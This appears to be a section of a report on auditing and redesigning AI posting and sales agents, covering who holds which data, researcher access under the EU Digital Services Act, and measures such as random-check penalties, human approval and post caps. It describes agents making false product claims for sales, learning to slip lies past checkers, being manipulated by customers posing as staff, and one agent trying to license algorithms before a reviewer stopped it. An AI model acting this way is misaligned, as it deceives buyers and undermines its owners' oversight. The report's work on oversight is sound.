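| | Owner | Platform | Regulator | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts and public replies | Its own | All | All | All, if it can collect them |
| Drafts, instructions and notes | Yes, unless a supplier keeps them | No | By legal demand | No |
| Which accounts belong together | Yes | Partly, from devices and logins | By legal demand | Only by inference |
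| Views and clicks | Its own | All | By legal demand | Some public counts |
| Refunds and complaints | Yes | Only for sales on the platform | By legal demand | Only public complaints |

A regulator can in principle inspect everything, but only after it has picked out one seller among thousands. Platforms are better placed to notice a network, but they can't check whether a claim matches the product file.

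An outsider can still run a useful experiment by asking the agent questions. Researchers could ask about the jug from accounts that mention a new baby and from accounts that don't, then compare the replies. If the agent made the lead claim to 20% of parents and 2% of everyone else, about 45 questions from each group of accounts should reveal the difference. Platforms may treat the researchers' accounts as fake, and the University of Zurich's experiment has made undisclosed research on social media a sensitive subject. But questioning a company's bot does much less harm than arguing with unsuspecting people.

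### Researchers' access under the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act could help outsiders audit a deployment by giving researchers access to data from platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), researchers can ask a platform directly for public data if they are independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. For non-public data, they must belong to a research institution and apply to a national regulator, which normally has 80 working days to respond. The research must concern systemic risks to the EU, which include harm to consumer protection, so a study of false advertising by posting agents would probably qualify.

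Researchers' access to platform data has been poor so far. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Weizenbaum Policy Paper 14* describes inconsistent application forms, stalled requests and unreliable data in the first year of access to public data. For non-public data, the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, some of them about advertising transparency or AI features. Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026), notes on a talk by Katrin Weller of the research institute GESIS, reports that regulators had approved none by mid-September. Weller also found the platforms' catalogues of available data superficial. Researchers have to apply separately for each platform, which is awkward for anyone following a network that posts on several. Even a successful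 applicant would get only the platform's data, not the drafts or refund records held by the agent's owner.

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Act, for misleading blue ticks, an inadequate advertising archive and a failure to give researchers public data, as SCL's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025) reports. In July 2026 it accepted X's plan to make public data free for eligible researchers and stop banning them from scraping it in its terms, though a board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient. X has six months to carry out the plan, followed by an independent audit, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). X has also asked an EU court to annul the fine, and the US Justice Department applied in September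 to support X, according to ABC News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026). Researchers therefore can't count on getting much data from X before 2027.

The Act also requires large platforms to keep public archives of advertisements. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act* reports that TikTok has promised to show each advertisement in full, with its links, and to update its archive faster. But these archives cover only posts that somebody pays the platform to show. A posting agent publishes ordinary posts, which never enter the archive even if they generate sales. The TikTok accounts in the Doublespeed hack would mostly have been missing from it for the same reason.

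### Changing the deployment

An audit finds problems after they start, so it makes sense to change the conditions that produce them as well.

Counting only sales that aren't returned slows learning and removes the reward only for lies that buyers discover. To discourage other lies, the seller can penalize the agent for false claims found in random checks. In the original jug example, the false post gains eight same-day sales, so if checkers read 5% of posts, the penalty must be worth more than 8/0.05 = 160 sales for the lie to lower the agent's score on average. The seller pays nothing, unlike with a legal fine, because the penalty exists only in the agent's score. However, the checkers catch only one in 20 false posts on average, and the agent may learn to write false claims that they tend to miss.

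Human approval of an agent's messages and sales helps when the reviewer takes it seriously. At Andon Labs, a reviewer stopped an agent from emailing the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to license its algorithms. A sale of MacBooks at $5 each, agreed after customers impersonated a member of staff, also fell through because a person had to complete each purchase. But approval is harder to sustain at high volume. Reading ten posts a day takes perhaps 20 minutes, while reading 500 replies at a minute each takes more than eight hours, so owners will be tempted to approve replies unread or let the agent send them without review. An owner who is happy with false posts will also approve them, and even a careful reviewer who sees one post at a time can miss a gradual change across posts.

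A cap on posts and replies limits spam and the number of people a false claim can reach, but it also reduces sales and leaves some customers without an answer. The cap has to apply to the owner, because an owner can evade a cap on each account by opening more accounts. An agent limited to one post a day can still write 50 drafts and publish the one that scores highest, which makes a rare false claim much more likely to go out. A seller who caps posts should therefore also limit the number of drafts, or remove unsupported claims before the agent chooses a draft.

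**Agent identification.** Each automated account could carry a visible label and an identifier that connects it to its owner. Readers would know they were dealing with a bot, and auditors could find all of a seller's accounts. The label may reduce clicks for honest sellers, as AI labels did in the NYU Stern field test. The sellers with the most to hide would not register their accounts and could pass them off as human, as Doublespeed did.
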